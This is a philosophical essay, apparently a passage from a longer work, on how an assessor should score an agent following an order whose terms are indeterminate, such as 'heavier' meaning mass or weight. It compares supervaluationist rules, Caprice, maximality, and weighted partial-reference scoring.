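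Pecking right gives a value of N + 1, and doing nothing gives N. Pecking left gives N + 2, the best result, if the new objects are blue, and N, the same as doing nothing, if they aren't. Nothing settles whether they are blue, so it seems indeterminate which way the bird ought to peck.

Williams then rewords the rule so that it counts the things of which it is *true* that they are blue. In classical logic this makes no difference, because "it is true that this is blue" and "this is blue" always have the same truth value. But the two can differ in truth value for someone who thinks borderline cases are special. If truth is truth on every sharpening, it isn't true that the new objects are blue, so they aren't counted. If truth is truth on at least one sharpening, it is true that they are blue (and also true that they aren't), so they count in full. On a third view, truth comes in degrees, and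 each object adds to the count the degree to which it is blue.

| How the borderline objects count | Value of pecking left | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| For nothing | N | Right |
| In full | N + 2 | Left |
| To degree 0.6 each | N + 1.2 | Left |
| To degree 0.4 each | N + 0.8 | Right |

Every row gives a definite value, so the reworded rule removes the indeterminacy. Williams regards this as a real advantage of these theories, since some apparent puzzles about what to do never arise. But it also means that a theory of truth now decides which way the bird should peck, and nothing about the bird's love of blue favours one theory over another. An assessor who adopts such a rule should therefore say which theory it relies on. (Adding up degrees is the simplest partial-reference rule.)

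The lowest-score rule also gives N for pecking left, but it differs from counting only definite cases. Suppose the bird values green things as much as blue ones and finds an object on the border between the two colours. A count of definite cases leaves the object out because it is neither definitely blue nor definitely green. But it is one or the other on every sharpening, so it adds 1 to the lowest score.

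### Spoon, fork and knife

Rewording the rule doesn't always help, because sometimes the comparison between options is indeterminate. Williams imagines a person with a bag of goods who can turn left to an arts charity or right to a charity for the homeless. Even if we know exactly how much good each gift would do, there may be no fact about how much art is worth one more night of someone sleeping rough.

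If truth means truth on every sharpening, it is neither true that turning left is permissible nor true that it is impermissible, and the same goes for turning right. A strict policy, which allows only what is truly permissible, then forbids both options. A lenient policy, which forbids only what is truly impermissible, allows both. Williams prefers the lenient policy here because such a policy is meant to give advice that people can follow, and they can follow "do either" but not "do neither". Those who equate truth with truth on some sharpening also allow both options, since they count each as truly permissible.

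For the crates, the strict policy amounts to the every-candidate rule and the lenient policy to the some-candidate rule. Williams tests both with a promise to bring the bower bird something blue. In one case, the only objects to hand are a blue plastic spoon and a greenish-blue plastic fork. In the other, they are the fork and a red plastic knife. Most of us would bring the spoon in the first case and the fork in the second. If a kept promise scores 1 and a broken one 0, the rules give these results:

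| Object | If the fork counts as blue | If it doesn't | Every candidate | Some candidate | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | 1 | 1 | Success | Success | Success |
| Fork | 1 | 0 | Failure | Success | Indeterminate |
| Knife | 0 | 0 | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The some-candidate rule can't explain why we should bring the spoon instead of the fork, and the every-candidate rule can't explain why we should bring the fork instead of the knife. The three-verdict rule puts the objects in the right order if "indeterminate" ranks between success and failure. Williams notes that degrees of truth also give this order, since the spoon is fully permissible, the fork is permissible to some degree, and the knife is not permissible at all.

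Williams also offers a reply that doesn't use degrees, based on a different version of supervaluationism in which exactly one sharpening is correct but it is indeterminate which. An agent may then do anything that isn't determinately wrong, so it may bring the fork even when the spoon is available. The defence of this rule is that a critic who stays neutral on the indeterminate question has no grounds to penalise the agent. If the agent ships A, anyone who penalises it for shipping the wrong crate must hold that B was the heavier. Someone who thinks that truth is supertruth can't use this defence, because on that view even a neutral critic can say that it isn't true that the agent was permitted to ship A.

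Even if bringing the fork is permissible, it seems wrong when there is a spoon. Williams argues that this is because an agent who brings the fork has to judge arbitrarily that it is blue, and could just as easily have judged that it isn't. The fault is in the agent's method, not the act, just as an unreliable coffee machine can produce an excellent cup. A good agent brings the spoon because that is the only reliable way to keep the promise. When the choice is between the fork and the knife, there is no reliable way to keep it, and the best the agent can do is bring the fork.

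This gives the right advice in both cases, but it is awkward for an assessor who records only whether each act was permissible, because the spoon and the fork would get the same mark. The assessor would need a second mark for how reliably the agent chose, whereas the three-verdict rule captures the difference with one mark. With a pass mark of 0.6, shipping both crates is like bringing the spoon, since it passes on either candidate and a reliable agent would do it. Caprice permits only actions that are best on some candidate, so it would forbid shipping both crates.

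### Can we evaluate an unsettled sentence at all?

Every rule so far assumes we can ask whether "A is heavier than B" is true on mass, even though nothing settles whether it is true. Fodor and Lepore argue in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated* that this question makes no sense, and that supervaluationism therefore can't explain how an unsettled sentence gets a value. Their argument concerns Al, a man with hair on one ninth of his head.

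1. A sharpening must respect conceptual truths. Supervaluationists agree, since this is why they reject sharpenings on which something is both red and pink.
2. There is no fact about whether a man with hair on one ninth of his head is bald.
3. No discovery could show that such men are definitely bald after all, so it is a conceptual truth that the matter is indeterminate.
4. A sharpening on which "Al is bald" is true, or on which it is false, makes the matter determinate and so violates that conceptual truth.
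5. So there are no acceptable sharpenings of "bald".

One possible answer comes from Fine's account of meaning, in which part of understanding a word is understanding how people could make it more precise. A sharpening therefore extends the word's meaning without changing it. We can tell it is an extension because everything that was definitely true or false before remains so.

Fodor and Lepore reply that the test should be whether conceptual truths survive, not whether definite truths do. If we reformed the calendar by skipping a day, so that the third of next month fell on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, "Tuesday" would apply to different days but keep its meaning. If we adopted a six-day week in which Wednesday followed Monday, the names of the days would change meaning. They count the indeterminacy of "Al is bald" as a conceptual truth.

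Supervaluationists can answer step 4 more directly with the logic of "definitely", which Williamson sets out in its simplest form. In this logic, "Al is definitely bald" is true on a sharpening only if "Al is bald" is true on *all* sharpenings. So even on a sharpening that counts Al as bald, it is true that it is indeterminate whether he is bald, because another sharpening counts him as not bald. The conceptual truth holds on every sharpening.

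Fodor and Lepore anticipate this kind of reply. They say that if a sentence can be true on a sharpening and still be indeterminate, then truth on a sharpening isn't ordinary truth, and it is a mystery why truth on every sharpening should amount to ordinary truth. A supervaluationist can answer that a word's use settles whatever all the acceptable ways of completing its meaning have in common. "A is heavier or B is heavier" is true because usage rules out every completion that would make it false. On this account, truth on a single sharpening is a device for working out what usage settles. It doesn't give "Al is bald" a truth value, and the theory doesn't need it to.

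Fodor and Lepore concede that supervaluation is more attractive when a sentence lacks a truth value only by accident. "The present king of France is male" lacks one because France happens to have no king, and we know what would have to change for the sentence to have one. The crate sentence "A is heavier than B" is partly like this, since it would be true if A were on Earth. But once we know that A has more mass and less weight than B, no further fact about the crates would settle whether the sentence is true, and in this respect it is like "Al is bald".

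The objection has less force against scoring than against a theory of meaning. An assessor can treat "ship the crate with more mass" and "ship the crate with more weight" as two precise orders that the firm might have given instead, and score the agent against each, without claiming that the firm's actual order means one on one sharpening and the other on another. Fodor and Lepore could still ask what these replacements have to do with the original order. The connection is practical, because the firm will have to choose between mass and weight to apply its order to crates like these, and if the agent passes on both, the firm will have no complaint whichever it chooses. This justifies calling the agent successful when it passes on every candidate, but not calling it a failure when it passes on only one.

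### Keeping truth classical

Roberts describes two other problems with equating truth with supertruth. We would normally say that "A is heavier" is true if and only if A is heavier, and that "B is heavier" is true if and only if B is heavier. Traditional supervaluationists can't accept both statements, because they hold that A is heavier or B is heavier. It would follow that one of the two sentences is true, and on their view neither is.

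The other problem, which Williamson raises as an objection, is that argument by cases fails. "A is heavier" can be supertrue only if the matter is settled, so from it we may infer "it is definite which crate is heavier". We may infer the same from "B is heavier". Argument by cases would then let us infer it from "A is heavier or B is heavier". But when the matter is unsettled, that premise is still supertrue and the conclusion is false. Roberts proposes to keep the sharpenings but stop equating truth with supertruth, which removes the gaps.

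Leitgeb (2023), in *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy*, develops a rival theory called Ramsey semantics. It starts from the same acceptable interpretations of the language, but holds that truth is truth on one of them, though no fact determines which. Leitgeb replaces classical semantics' appeal to "the intended interpretation" with the weaker claim that some acceptable interpretation gives sentences their truth values.

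Leitgeb opens with an example from the theory of real numbers, where mathematicians usually define square roots only for numbers that aren't negative. The definition makes it true that 2 is the square root of 4 and false that 2 is the square root of 9, but it leaves open whether 2 is the square root of −4. Supervaluationists hold that "2 is the square root of −4" is neither true nor false. Leitgeb holds that it is one or the other, though the facts don't determine which, so "truth may outrun the facts". Epistemicists would say that the facts do determine which. An earlier draft of *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy* treats Newton's "mass" in the same way.

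The draft also distinguishes Ramsey semantics from the view that truth is truth on some interpretation. The difference lies in the order of "some" and "every":

- Truth on some interpretation: for every sentence S, S is true if and only if there is an acceptable interpretation on which S is true.
- Ramsey semantics: there is an acceptable interpretation such that, for every sentence S, S is true if and only if S is true on that interpretation.

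Ramsey semantics applies one interpretation to all the sentences at once, which matters when an agent switches between candidates. Suppose an agent is told twice to ship the heavier crate, and it ships A on Monday and B on Tuesday. If we mark each shipment by the some-candidate rule, both succeed. On Leitgeb's view, the agent shipped the heavier crate on exactly one of the two days, although no fact determines which.

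Ramsey semantics makes every sentence either true or false, so it keeps argument by cases and the usual link between "A is heavier" and "'A is heavier' is true". It is less helpful for marking a single shipment, because if the agent ships A once, the theory implies that the agent either shipped the heavier crate or didn't, but gives the assessor no way to tell which. The assessor can reason about the result in classical logic, but any mark based on the facts must still depend on what holds on every candidate.

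## Whether a compromise action can be correct

Assume for simplicity that the agent can't reach the firm to ask what it meant. Shipping both crates meets the order whether "heavier" refers to mass or weight, but it isn't the agent's best option on either candidate. It scores 0.7 on both, while shipping A alone would have scored 1 on mass and shipping B alone would have scored 1 on weight. An assessor who counts what holds on every candidate will find that the action meets the order, which supports marking it correct, and that a better action was available, which supports marking it incorrect.

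### The Cabinet

The case against compromise comes from Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), which builds on a thought experiment by Peter van Inwagen. Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. It rearranges its occupant so thoroughly that there is no fact about whether Omega, the person who comes out, is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that costs about $100 now and will pay Omega thousands. If Alpha refuses, Alpha will spend the money on a last party. Alpha knows all this and cares only about what happens to Alpha.

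Williams assigns a value of −100 to Alpha's life up to the Cabinet. Further years of life add 100, riches add 100 and the party adds 10. If Alpha is Omega, investing brings the years and the riches, for a total of +100. If Alpha is not Omega, investing brings neither.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave its occupant a 50 percent chance of surviving unharmed and otherwise replaced them with somebody else, Alpha could weight each column by 0.5. Investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting would have an expected value of −40, so Alpha should invest.

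That calculation doesn't work for the Cabinet, because there is no unknown fact for Alpha to be half confident about. A confidence of 0.5 is wrong on both sharpenings, since Alpha should be certain of surviving on the one where Alpha is Omega and certain of not surviving on the other.

*Classicism and Indeterminacy* (Williams, 2011) combines indeterminacy with real chance to show how they differ. A bag holds a patch of colour that is equally likely to be clearly red or a particular shade on the border between red and orange. If that shade counts as red, the right degree of belief that the patch is red is 1, and if it doesn't, the right degree is 0.5. Somebody who treats the shade as having a 50 percent chance of being red will arrive at 0.75, which is wrong whether or not the shade counts as red.

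Without probabilities, Williams turns to Caprice, a rule Weatherson named in *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*. An act is permissible if and only if it is best, or tied for best, on at least one sharpening. Investing is best if Alpha is Omega and rejecting is best if not, so Alpha may do either.

The size of the prize makes no difference. If Omega stood to receive millions, rejecting would still be best on the second sharpening, and Caprice would still allow it. Some hard choices do seem to remain unsettled when a small bonus is added to one option. Williams's *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* describes somebody who must either repay a debt or use the money for an emergency in their home village. If a card company offered to add 0.5 percent to donations made with its card, that would settle which card to use but not whether to donate. It is much harder to believe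 that no bonus, however large, could settle whether to donate.

### Why Caprice forbids the hedge

For the crates, Caprice permits shipping A, which is best on mass, and shipping B, which is best on weight. It forbids shipping both. The reasoning behind the ban is short:

1. If "heavier" refers to mass, the agent ought to ship A alone, so it ought not to ship both.
2. If "heavier" refers to weight, the agent ought to ship B alone, so it ought not to ship both.
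3. Whatever holds on every sharpening is definitely the case.
4. So the agent definitely ought not to ship both.

In *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, Williams calls this pattern of reasoning negative dominance and points out that it fails under ordinary uncertainty. Suppose ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a flood is coming. A rescuer who blocks one shaft saves everyone if the miners are in it and drowns all ten if they are in the other. If the rescuer does nothing, one miner drowns either way. Doing nothing is second best wherever the miners are, but a rescuer who has no idea where they are should still do nothing, because blocking a shaft at random would kill five people on average.

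Williams holds that the reasoning is still sound for indeterminacy. The rescuer ought to hedge because there is a fact about where the miners are that the rescuer doesn't know. The agent with the crates isn't ignorant of anything, so on each sharpening it has no excuse for doing less than the best.

The every-candidate rule uses the same sharpenings and approves the hedge, because it asks about a different sentence.

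| Claim about shipping both | On mass | On weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent shipped the heavier crate | True | True | Supertrue |
| The agent did the best thing it could | False | False | Superfalse |

These results don't conflict, and supervaluationism gives no basis for choosing between them. An assessor has to decide whether to score success (the agent met the goal well enough) or optimality (no other act would have met it better).

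Many norms require only success. In another of Williams's cases, the broker offers Alpha a holiday now in exchange for forced labour by Omega later. The bargain is a good one if Alpha is Omega, but otherwise it is morally repugnant. Alpha can decline and be sure of having done nothing wrong, though Alpha misses an opportunity if Alpha is Omega. An order to ship a crate is largely a norm of this kind, since the firm wants the crate to arrive and would also like to avoid waste.

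If the order had said "ship the crate with more mass", shipping both would have been careless, because the agent could have avoided the waste without giving anything up. With "heavier", the agent can avoid it only by scoring zero on one of the candidates. Caprice forbids shipping both in either case, however small the waste. If shipping the extra crate lowered the score by only 0.01, the hedge would score 0.99 on mass and 0.99 on weight, and Caprice would still forbid it while permitting an act that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. If the extra crate didn't lower the score, the hedge would tie for best and become permissible.

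Oddly, the ban also lets the firm truly say that the agent ought to have done something better, even though the firm can't say what without first deciding what "heavier" means. Success therefore seems a better standard than optimality for scoring how well an agent follows a goal, except when the assessor can name the better act.

### Choosing at random

Caprice determines which acts are permissible but not how to choose among them. An agent could follow the rule and still always go by mass, or invest in the Cabinet case only when the prize was above some figure. Williams wanted a model on which the choice is truly arbitrary, so he added a second rule, Randomize, under which the agent should choose each act with a probability equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it.

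Randomize gives plausible results for speech. Suppose there are 100 acceptable places to draw the line between red and orange along a series of colour patches, and 70 of them make a given patch red. A speaker following the rule will call that patch red 70 percent of the time. Only one of the 100 places falls between any two neighbouring patches, so the speaker will almost always deny that one is red and the next is not. People also tend to deny such claims about patches they can barely tell apart.

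For the crates, Randomize gives A and B a chance of one half each, on the further assumption that mass and weight count equally. But it doesn't allow the agent to toss a coin. Williams distinguishes choosing at random, where the agent simply picks, from letting a random device decide. To see the difference, suppose the broker adds a bonus worth 1 if Alpha lets a fair coin decide.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
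|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |
| Toss the coin | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = +56 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94 |

Tossing the coin is second best in both columns, so Caprice forbids it. Picking at random is permissible because it results in either investing or rejecting, each of which is best on one sharpening. Williams admits that this result is puzzling but accepts it, arguing in part that an agent who picks has taken a side that can guide later choices. An assessor who sees only that crate A arrived can't tell whether the agent picked or tossed the coin, and would have to look into how the agent decided.

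Randomize also does badly across many agents. If a hundred firms give the same order to a hundred agents that all follow Randomize, about fifty will ship A and fifty will ship B. On either candidate, the average score is then about 0.5, compared with 0.7 if all of them had shipped both. Anyone responsible for all hundred agents would therefore have good reason to want them all to ship both, which Caprice forbids.

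### The case for compromise

Williams acknowledges a drawback of the view with a medical example. A patient is on the border between life and death. Expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. A third option, a cheap treatment, works moderately well. If the doctors merely didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment could easily be the right choice, since it might help and would leave money for others. But if there is no fact about whether the patient is alive, Caprice forbids the cheap treatment, and the doctors must choose arbitrarily between the other two options.

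The same difficulty arises in a choice between three bets. The first pays $1 if red comes up, the second pays 45 cents whatever happens, and the third pays $1 if black comes up. One of the two colours must come up, but nothing is known about how likely each is. Taking the 45 cents seems reasonable, yet Caprice forbids it. If the probability of red is *p*, the first bet is worth *p* dollars and the third is worth 1 − *p* dollars, so one of them is always worth at least 50 cents and the 45 cents is never the best option.

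A defender of Williams can reply that this is a case of ignorance, where negative dominance was never meant to apply. We can test this reply by replacing the unknown colour with a patch in plain view on the border between red and orange. One bet pays $1 if the patch is red, another pays $1 if it isn't, and the third pays 45 cents either way. Nothing is unknown in this case, but a person who prefers the 45 cents to a bet settled by an arbitrary ruling on the word "red" doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

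The reasoning also gives a bad result if the future is indeterminate, as some philosophers think. Suppose the miners haven't entered the mine, and there is no fact yet about which shaft they will use. On each sharpening, blocking one particular shaft is best, so the rescuer would have to block one of them and risk ten lives to save one. Williams agrees that this is unacceptable but blames the claim that the future is indeterminate in this way. Someone who finds that claim plausible could just as well blame negative dominance.

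Negative dominance looks right in some cases. The philosopher James Joyce has argued that if a person's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, some set that obeys them is certain to be more accurate. One objection is that accuracy can reasonably be measured in several ways, and each may favour a different replacement. Williams answers that even if it is indeterminate which measure is correct, the original beliefs are flawed on every measure, so the person should adopt one of the replacements. This is persuasive, but the original beliefs have little in their favour. They may be much worse than one of the replacements on every measure, whereas shipping both crates is the only one of the three shipments that avoids a zero.

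### Ways to let the hedge back in

One repair is to let the agent consider opinions that divide confidence between the two sharpenings, mass and weight, as well as opinions wholly in favour of one. If *w* is the share given to mass, shipping A is worth *w*, shipping B is worth 1 − *w* and shipping both is worth 0.7. Shipping both is best whenever *w* is between 0.3 and 0.7, so Caprice now permits it.

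Isaac Levi, who developed the theory of decisions with sets of probabilities, requires such mixtures for ordinary uncertainty. Williams argues that adding them for indeterminacy would be ad hoc, because no sharpening supports a divided opinion. Adding them would also erase the difference between there being no fact and not knowing the fact, which was the reason for giving up probabilities. It would permit some hedges, but the sure 45 cents would still be forbidden, because each of the other bets is worth 50 cents even at *w* = 0.5.

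A second repair is to let attitudes to risk count, since somebody who dislikes risk might still prefer 45 cents for certain to an even chance of $1. By itself this doesn't help with the crates, because neither sharpening contains any risk. If "heavier" refers to mass, shipping A is certain to score 1. The repair has an effect only if it treats the spread of scores across sharpenings as if it were a risk.

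The most cautious way to do that is the lowest-score rule, which approves both the hedge and the 45 cents. But in the Cabinet case, Alpha must reject the offer under this rule no matter how much Omega would receive, because the worst result of investing is always lower (−100 against −90). Williams objects that an agent who always ignores Omega's interests is treating Omega as a different person. Such an agent hasn't respected the indeterminacy. A milder aversion to risk would avoid this result but require weights on the columns.

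The third repair is to supply those weights and rank each act by the weighted sum of its scores. With equal weights, the agent ships both crates and Alpha invests. Alpha would invest whenever the weight on being Omega was above 0.1. Unlike Caprice, this method takes the size of the prize into account, but it requires a common scale across the sharpenings and a reason for the weights. Williams thinks that anyone who chooses this way without believing in a hidden fact is best understood as holding that truth comes in degrees, and so as giving up classical logic.

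A fourth option needs no weights. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for choosing without exact probabilities, among them one called maximality. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, puts it simply: one option is preferable to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability distribution in the set, and an agent may choose anything to which no other option is preferable. With sharpenings in place of distributions, the rule differs from Caprice as follows:

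- Caprice forbids an act if, on every sharpening, some act is better.
- Maximality forbids an act if some act is better on every sharpening.

Shipping A is better than shipping both only on mass, and shipping B is better only on weight. No single act is better on both mass and weight, so maximality permits shipping both. To fault an act under this rule, a critic must name one act that is better on every sharpening. The rule's weakness is that it permits a great deal. If shipping both were impossible, it would let the agent ship neither, because shipping A is better than shipping neither on mass but only equal on weight. An assessor can rule this out by also forbidding any act that another act beats on one sharpening and at least equals on the rest.

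| Rule | Shipping both crates | The sure 45 cents | The broker's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caprice | Forbidden | Forbidden | Either choice allowed |
| Caprice with mixed opinions | Allowed | Forbidden | Either choice allowed |
| Lowest score | Required | Required | Must reject |
| Equal weights | Required | Forbidden | Must invest |
| Maximality | Allowed | Allowed | Either choice allowed |

Maximality is the only rule here that permits caution without requiring it, so it is a reasonable minimum standard. An assessor who has to rank the acts it permits will need a stronger rule.

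### When permission itself is indeterminate

All these rules sort acts into the permissible and the impermissible. Rinard (2015), in *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities*, argues that a decision theory needn't do this. Rinard considers a person whose beliefs fit a set of probability functions, and treats each function as a supervaluationist treats a sharpening. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on all the functions and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible on all of them. If the functions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

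The verdict on a series of acts can be determinate even when the verdicts on the individual acts are not. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, illustrates this with a pair of bets devised by Adam Elga. One bet loses 10 if some unknown claim is true and wins 15 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain 5. On Rinard's view, it is indeterminate whether refusing each bet on its own is permissible. The view also implies, correctly, that refusing both is determinately impermissible, because on every probability function some other course is better.

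Bradley then gives a case where the same feature causes trouble. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A person first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on blue, then, for a separate draw, between a bet on "not blue" and a bet on "not red". Each winning bet pays 1. Many people choose red and then "not red", because the chances of those are known to be one third and two thirds. Together the two bets are worth exactly 1, whatever the urn contains. If fewer than 30 marbles are blue, red with "not blue" is worth more, and if more than 30 are blue, blue with "not red" is worth more. The cautious pair is therefore never strictly best, and Rinard's view makes a preference for it determinately impermissible. (With exactly 30 blue marbles all the pairs tie, but Bradley argues that indifference can't explain a firm preference for known chances.)

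A supporter of Rinard could deny that this caution is rational. Bradley replies that one reason for representing beliefs with sets of probabilities was to explain it. That reply has less force here, because an assessor of indeterminate goals has other reasons for using several sharpenings. But the crate example raises the same problem. If "permissible" means "best", it is indeterminate whether shipping only A is permissible, but shipping both crates is determinately impermissible, and so is shipping neither, which means an agent that made sure the right crate arrived would get the same mark as one that did nothing.

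Rinard's three-way verdict is more useful when the assessor applies it to success. It then becomes the three-verdict rule, which again distinguishes shipping both from shipping neither. The assessor doesn't have to convert "indeterminate" to a pass or a fail. If an agent handles ten unrelated orders and six succeed, one fails and three are indeterminate, the assessor can report a success rate between 60 and 90 percent. A manager who pays a bonus at 50 percent can pay it without deciding what any of the disputed words mean. If the bonus starts at 80 percent, the manager will have to decide what some of them mean. The agent's record doesn't settle that, so the manager should openly treat it as a new decision about the orders.

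## Partial-reference scoring: credit in proportion

Partial-reference scoring gives each agent a single number, which a manager needs to rank ten agents or divide one bonus among them. If "heavier" refers partly to mass and partly to weight, an agent that ships only the crate with more mass has done part of what the firm ordered, so it gets partial credit.

An act's total score is the sum of its satisfaction scores on each candidate, each multiplied by that candidate's weight. The weights sum to 1. As before, *w* is the share that goes to mass, so the other candidate, weight, gets 1 − *w*. An act that scores *m* on mass and *g* on weight gets *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *g*.

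| What the agent does | Score | If *w* = 0.5 | If *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships A | *w* | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Ships B | 1 − *w* | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ships both crates | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Alternates (average over ten orders) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ships neither, with or without a true remark | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out asking because the principal's reply changes the weights, putting all the weight on one candidate. Of the other acts, shipping both crates is again best when *w* is between 0.3 and 0.7, while A is best above that range and B is best below it. The penalty for waste sets these limits. If the penalty for the extra crate were only 0.1, shipping both would be best for any *w* between 0.1 and 0.9.

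The effect of the weights also depends on the stakes. Suppose *w* is 0.5, but the firm values a success on weight twice as much as a success on mass. The acts then rank exactly as they would if it valued them equally and *w* were one third. So two assessors who argue about *w* may actually disagree about how much each success is worth to the firm.

The rule takes from Field the idea that a word can refer partly to several things, but Field's rule for truth has no degrees. *Degree supervaluational logic* (Williams 2010) lists Field's 1973 theory among the uses of supervaluationism, in which a sentence that is true on only one of two candidates is neither true nor false, rather than half true. An assessor who gives half marks for shipping A has added the numbers to Field's theory and needs to say where they come from.

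### Where the weights could come from

One way to set the proportions is to count sharpenings. Williams describes a version of supervaluationism on which a sentence that is true on 90 percent of the sharpenings is determinate to degree 0.9. The crates example has two sharpenings, mass and weight, so each would get 0.5.

But the count depends on how finely we divide the candidates. Physicists can define a crate's weight as the pull of gravity alone, as that pull less the effect of the planet's spin, or as the force that a scale registers in the surrounding air. All three definitions put B ahead of A. If we count them separately, there are four sharpenings, *w* falls to 0.25, and shipping B scores 0.75. Shipping B then replaces shipping both as the best act, even though we have learned nothing new about what the firm wanted.

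Counting gets harder when there are infinitely many sharpenings. Suppose the line between heavy and light crates could fall anywhere from 100 to 400 kilograms, and we want to know to what degree a 200-kilogram crate counts as heavy. One third of the possible lines fall below 200 if we measure in kilograms, but half do if we measure in doublings, because 200 is one doubling above 100 and 400 is two. Williams is agnostic about whether there is a single right way to measure an infinite set of sharpenings.

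Williams suggests that the weight of a group of sharpenings could also depend on how well it fits the facts that fix the word's meaning, but expects any such measure to be controversial. Newton's "mass" shows why. Relativistic mass and rest mass each satisfy one of the two Newtonian beliefs in Field's example, so each gets one out of two. Newtonians also believed that the total mass of colliding bodies stays the same. This is true of relativistic mass but not of the sum of the bodies' rest masses, so if we include this belief, relativistic mass gets two out of three. As Papineau argues, nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions help define its terms, so nothing determines whether to include this one.

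The assessor could also look at past use. Suppose, contrary to the original example, that the firm's records show how it compared its crates. A beam balance with standard counterweights gives the same reading on the Moon as on Earth, so it measures mass, while a spring scale measures weight. If the firm used the balance 60 times out of 100, the assessor might set *w* at 0.6. This method's weakness is that the firm may have used the balance because it was cheaper. If the firm had used the balance 95 times out of 100, we might conclude that "heavier" had meant mass all along.

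The same goes for fit. The more the evidence favors one candidate, the weaker the case for calling the reference indeterminate, since a candidate has to fit the word at least as well as its rivals. So when a word really has two candidates, their weights should be fairly close to equal, and that is when a decent hedge scores best.

An assessor who trusts none of these sources can choose the weights, as an examiner sets the marks for each question. The assessor then makes no claim about what "heavier" refers to, but the method is fair only if the weights are chosen before the assessor sees what the agent did. Preferably, the firm would also agree to them.

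### Quantitative supervaluationism

In *Quantitative supervaluationism*, Iacona and Iaquinto (2025) work out a logic for weights of this kind. They give each sharpening a number, called its proximity, and the proximities sum to 1. A sentence's value is the sum of the proximities of the sharpenings on which it is true. Williams's count is the special case in which all sharpenings have the same proximity.

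Suppose *w* is 0.6. Then "A is heavier than B" has a value of 0.6, and "B is heavier than A" has a value of 0.4. "One of them is heavier than the other" has a value of 1, and "each is heavier than the other" has a value of 0. An older kind of logic with degrees of truth would give these last two sentences 0.6 and 0.4, because it assigns an "or" sentence the value of its higher part and an "and" sentence the value of its lower part. Iacona and Iaquinto's logic preserves penumbral connections, so it avoids the mistake that Fine's pink and red blob exposed.

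An assessor needs the same care with orders that have several parts. Averaging separate marks for the two tasks would give 0.5 to an agent that loads crate A first but logs crate B. If the firm needed both tasks to concern the same crate, the agent should score 0.

A series of actions can disobey an instruction completely even when each action scores almost 1. Suppose a builder tells an agent never to turn a heap of gravel into something that isn't a heap, and the agent takes the gravel away in 100 shovelfuls. If there are 100 equally good places to draw the line, one at each shovelful, every removal obeys the instruction to degree 0.99. The whole series disobeys it on every sharpening, so it scores 0, but an assessor who averaged the scores for the shovelfuls would give it 0.99. In Iacona and Iaquinto's logic, the conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of 1 by as much as the sum of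 the premises' shortfalls, and here 100 shortfalls of 0.01 add up to 1.

Iacona and Iaquinto interpret the values in two ways. A value may be a degree of truth, which they call verity, following the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. Proximity then measures how admissible a sharpening is, given what the words mean. A value may instead be a credibility, the degree to which someone ought rationally to accept the sentence. They think the case for credibility is stronger because it fits any theory of vagueness. An epistemicist can say that a sentence with a credibility of 0.6 is also true or false, and someone who thinks vague sentences are never true or false can use the same number. The arithmetic is the same either way, but only the epistemicist can treat a mark of 0.6 for shipping A as an estimate of a hidden mark.

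A degree of truth can't replace the satisfaction score. One delivery may take an hour and another two, yet both may count as prompt on every sharpening of "prompt". "The delivery was prompt" then has a truth value of 1 for both, so only the satisfaction scores can reflect that the faster one was better. Similarly, "the agent shipped the heavier crate" has a truth value of 1 when the agent ships both crates, and the satisfaction score is 0.7 because of the waste.

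Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book on degrees of truth, points out that a degree of 0.6 might instead call for a disposition to judge the sentence true 60 percent of the time. Under the weighted sum, an agent has no reason to act that way. With *w* at 0.6, shipping A in six orders out of ten and B in the other four averages 0.52, while shipping A every time averages 0.6.

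### One imperfect candidate

Weights that sum to 1 show only how well candidates fit relative to each other. This matters when a term has only one serious candidate and that candidate fits poorly. Suppose the order is for "the heavier crate, the red one", both crates are on Earth, and the heavier one is orange. The assessor rates that crate's fit with the order at 0.6, and the agent ships it without error.

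If the assessor uses the fit as the weight, perfect pursuit scores 0.6, because the other 0.4 goes to no candidate. The agent loses marks for a defect in the order and scores the same as an agent that did a mediocre job with a flawless order. If the firm's bonus starts at 0.7, nobody who receives this order can earn it.

If the assessor rescales the weights to sum to 1, the only candidate gets all of the weight and perfect pursuit scores 1. That is fair to the agent, but the score no longer shows the defect in the order, so a firm that kept only these scores would never learn that it writes bad orders. The score would still be 1 if the fit were 0.1, even though most people would then doubt that the order referred to this crate at all.

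With a single candidate, the apparent compromise of dividing by the best attainable score is the same as rescaling. The perfect shipment gets 0.6/0.6 = 1, and a half-finished job gets 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Dividing makes a difference only when there are several candidates. In the original case, with *w* at 0.5 and no chance to ask, the best attainable score is 0.7, so shipping both gets 1 and shipping A gets about 0.71. If the budget covers only one shipment, the best attainable score drops to 0.5, and shipping A gets 1.

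That is a reasonable judgement of the agent, which could have done no better, but the firm is no better served than before. Dividing by the best attainable score also means that an agent can waste half the budget, which lowers that score, and then get full marks for what remains. To prevent this, the assessor has to fix the list of options when the order arrives. The method also fails if no option scores above zero, because there is then no positive score to divide by.

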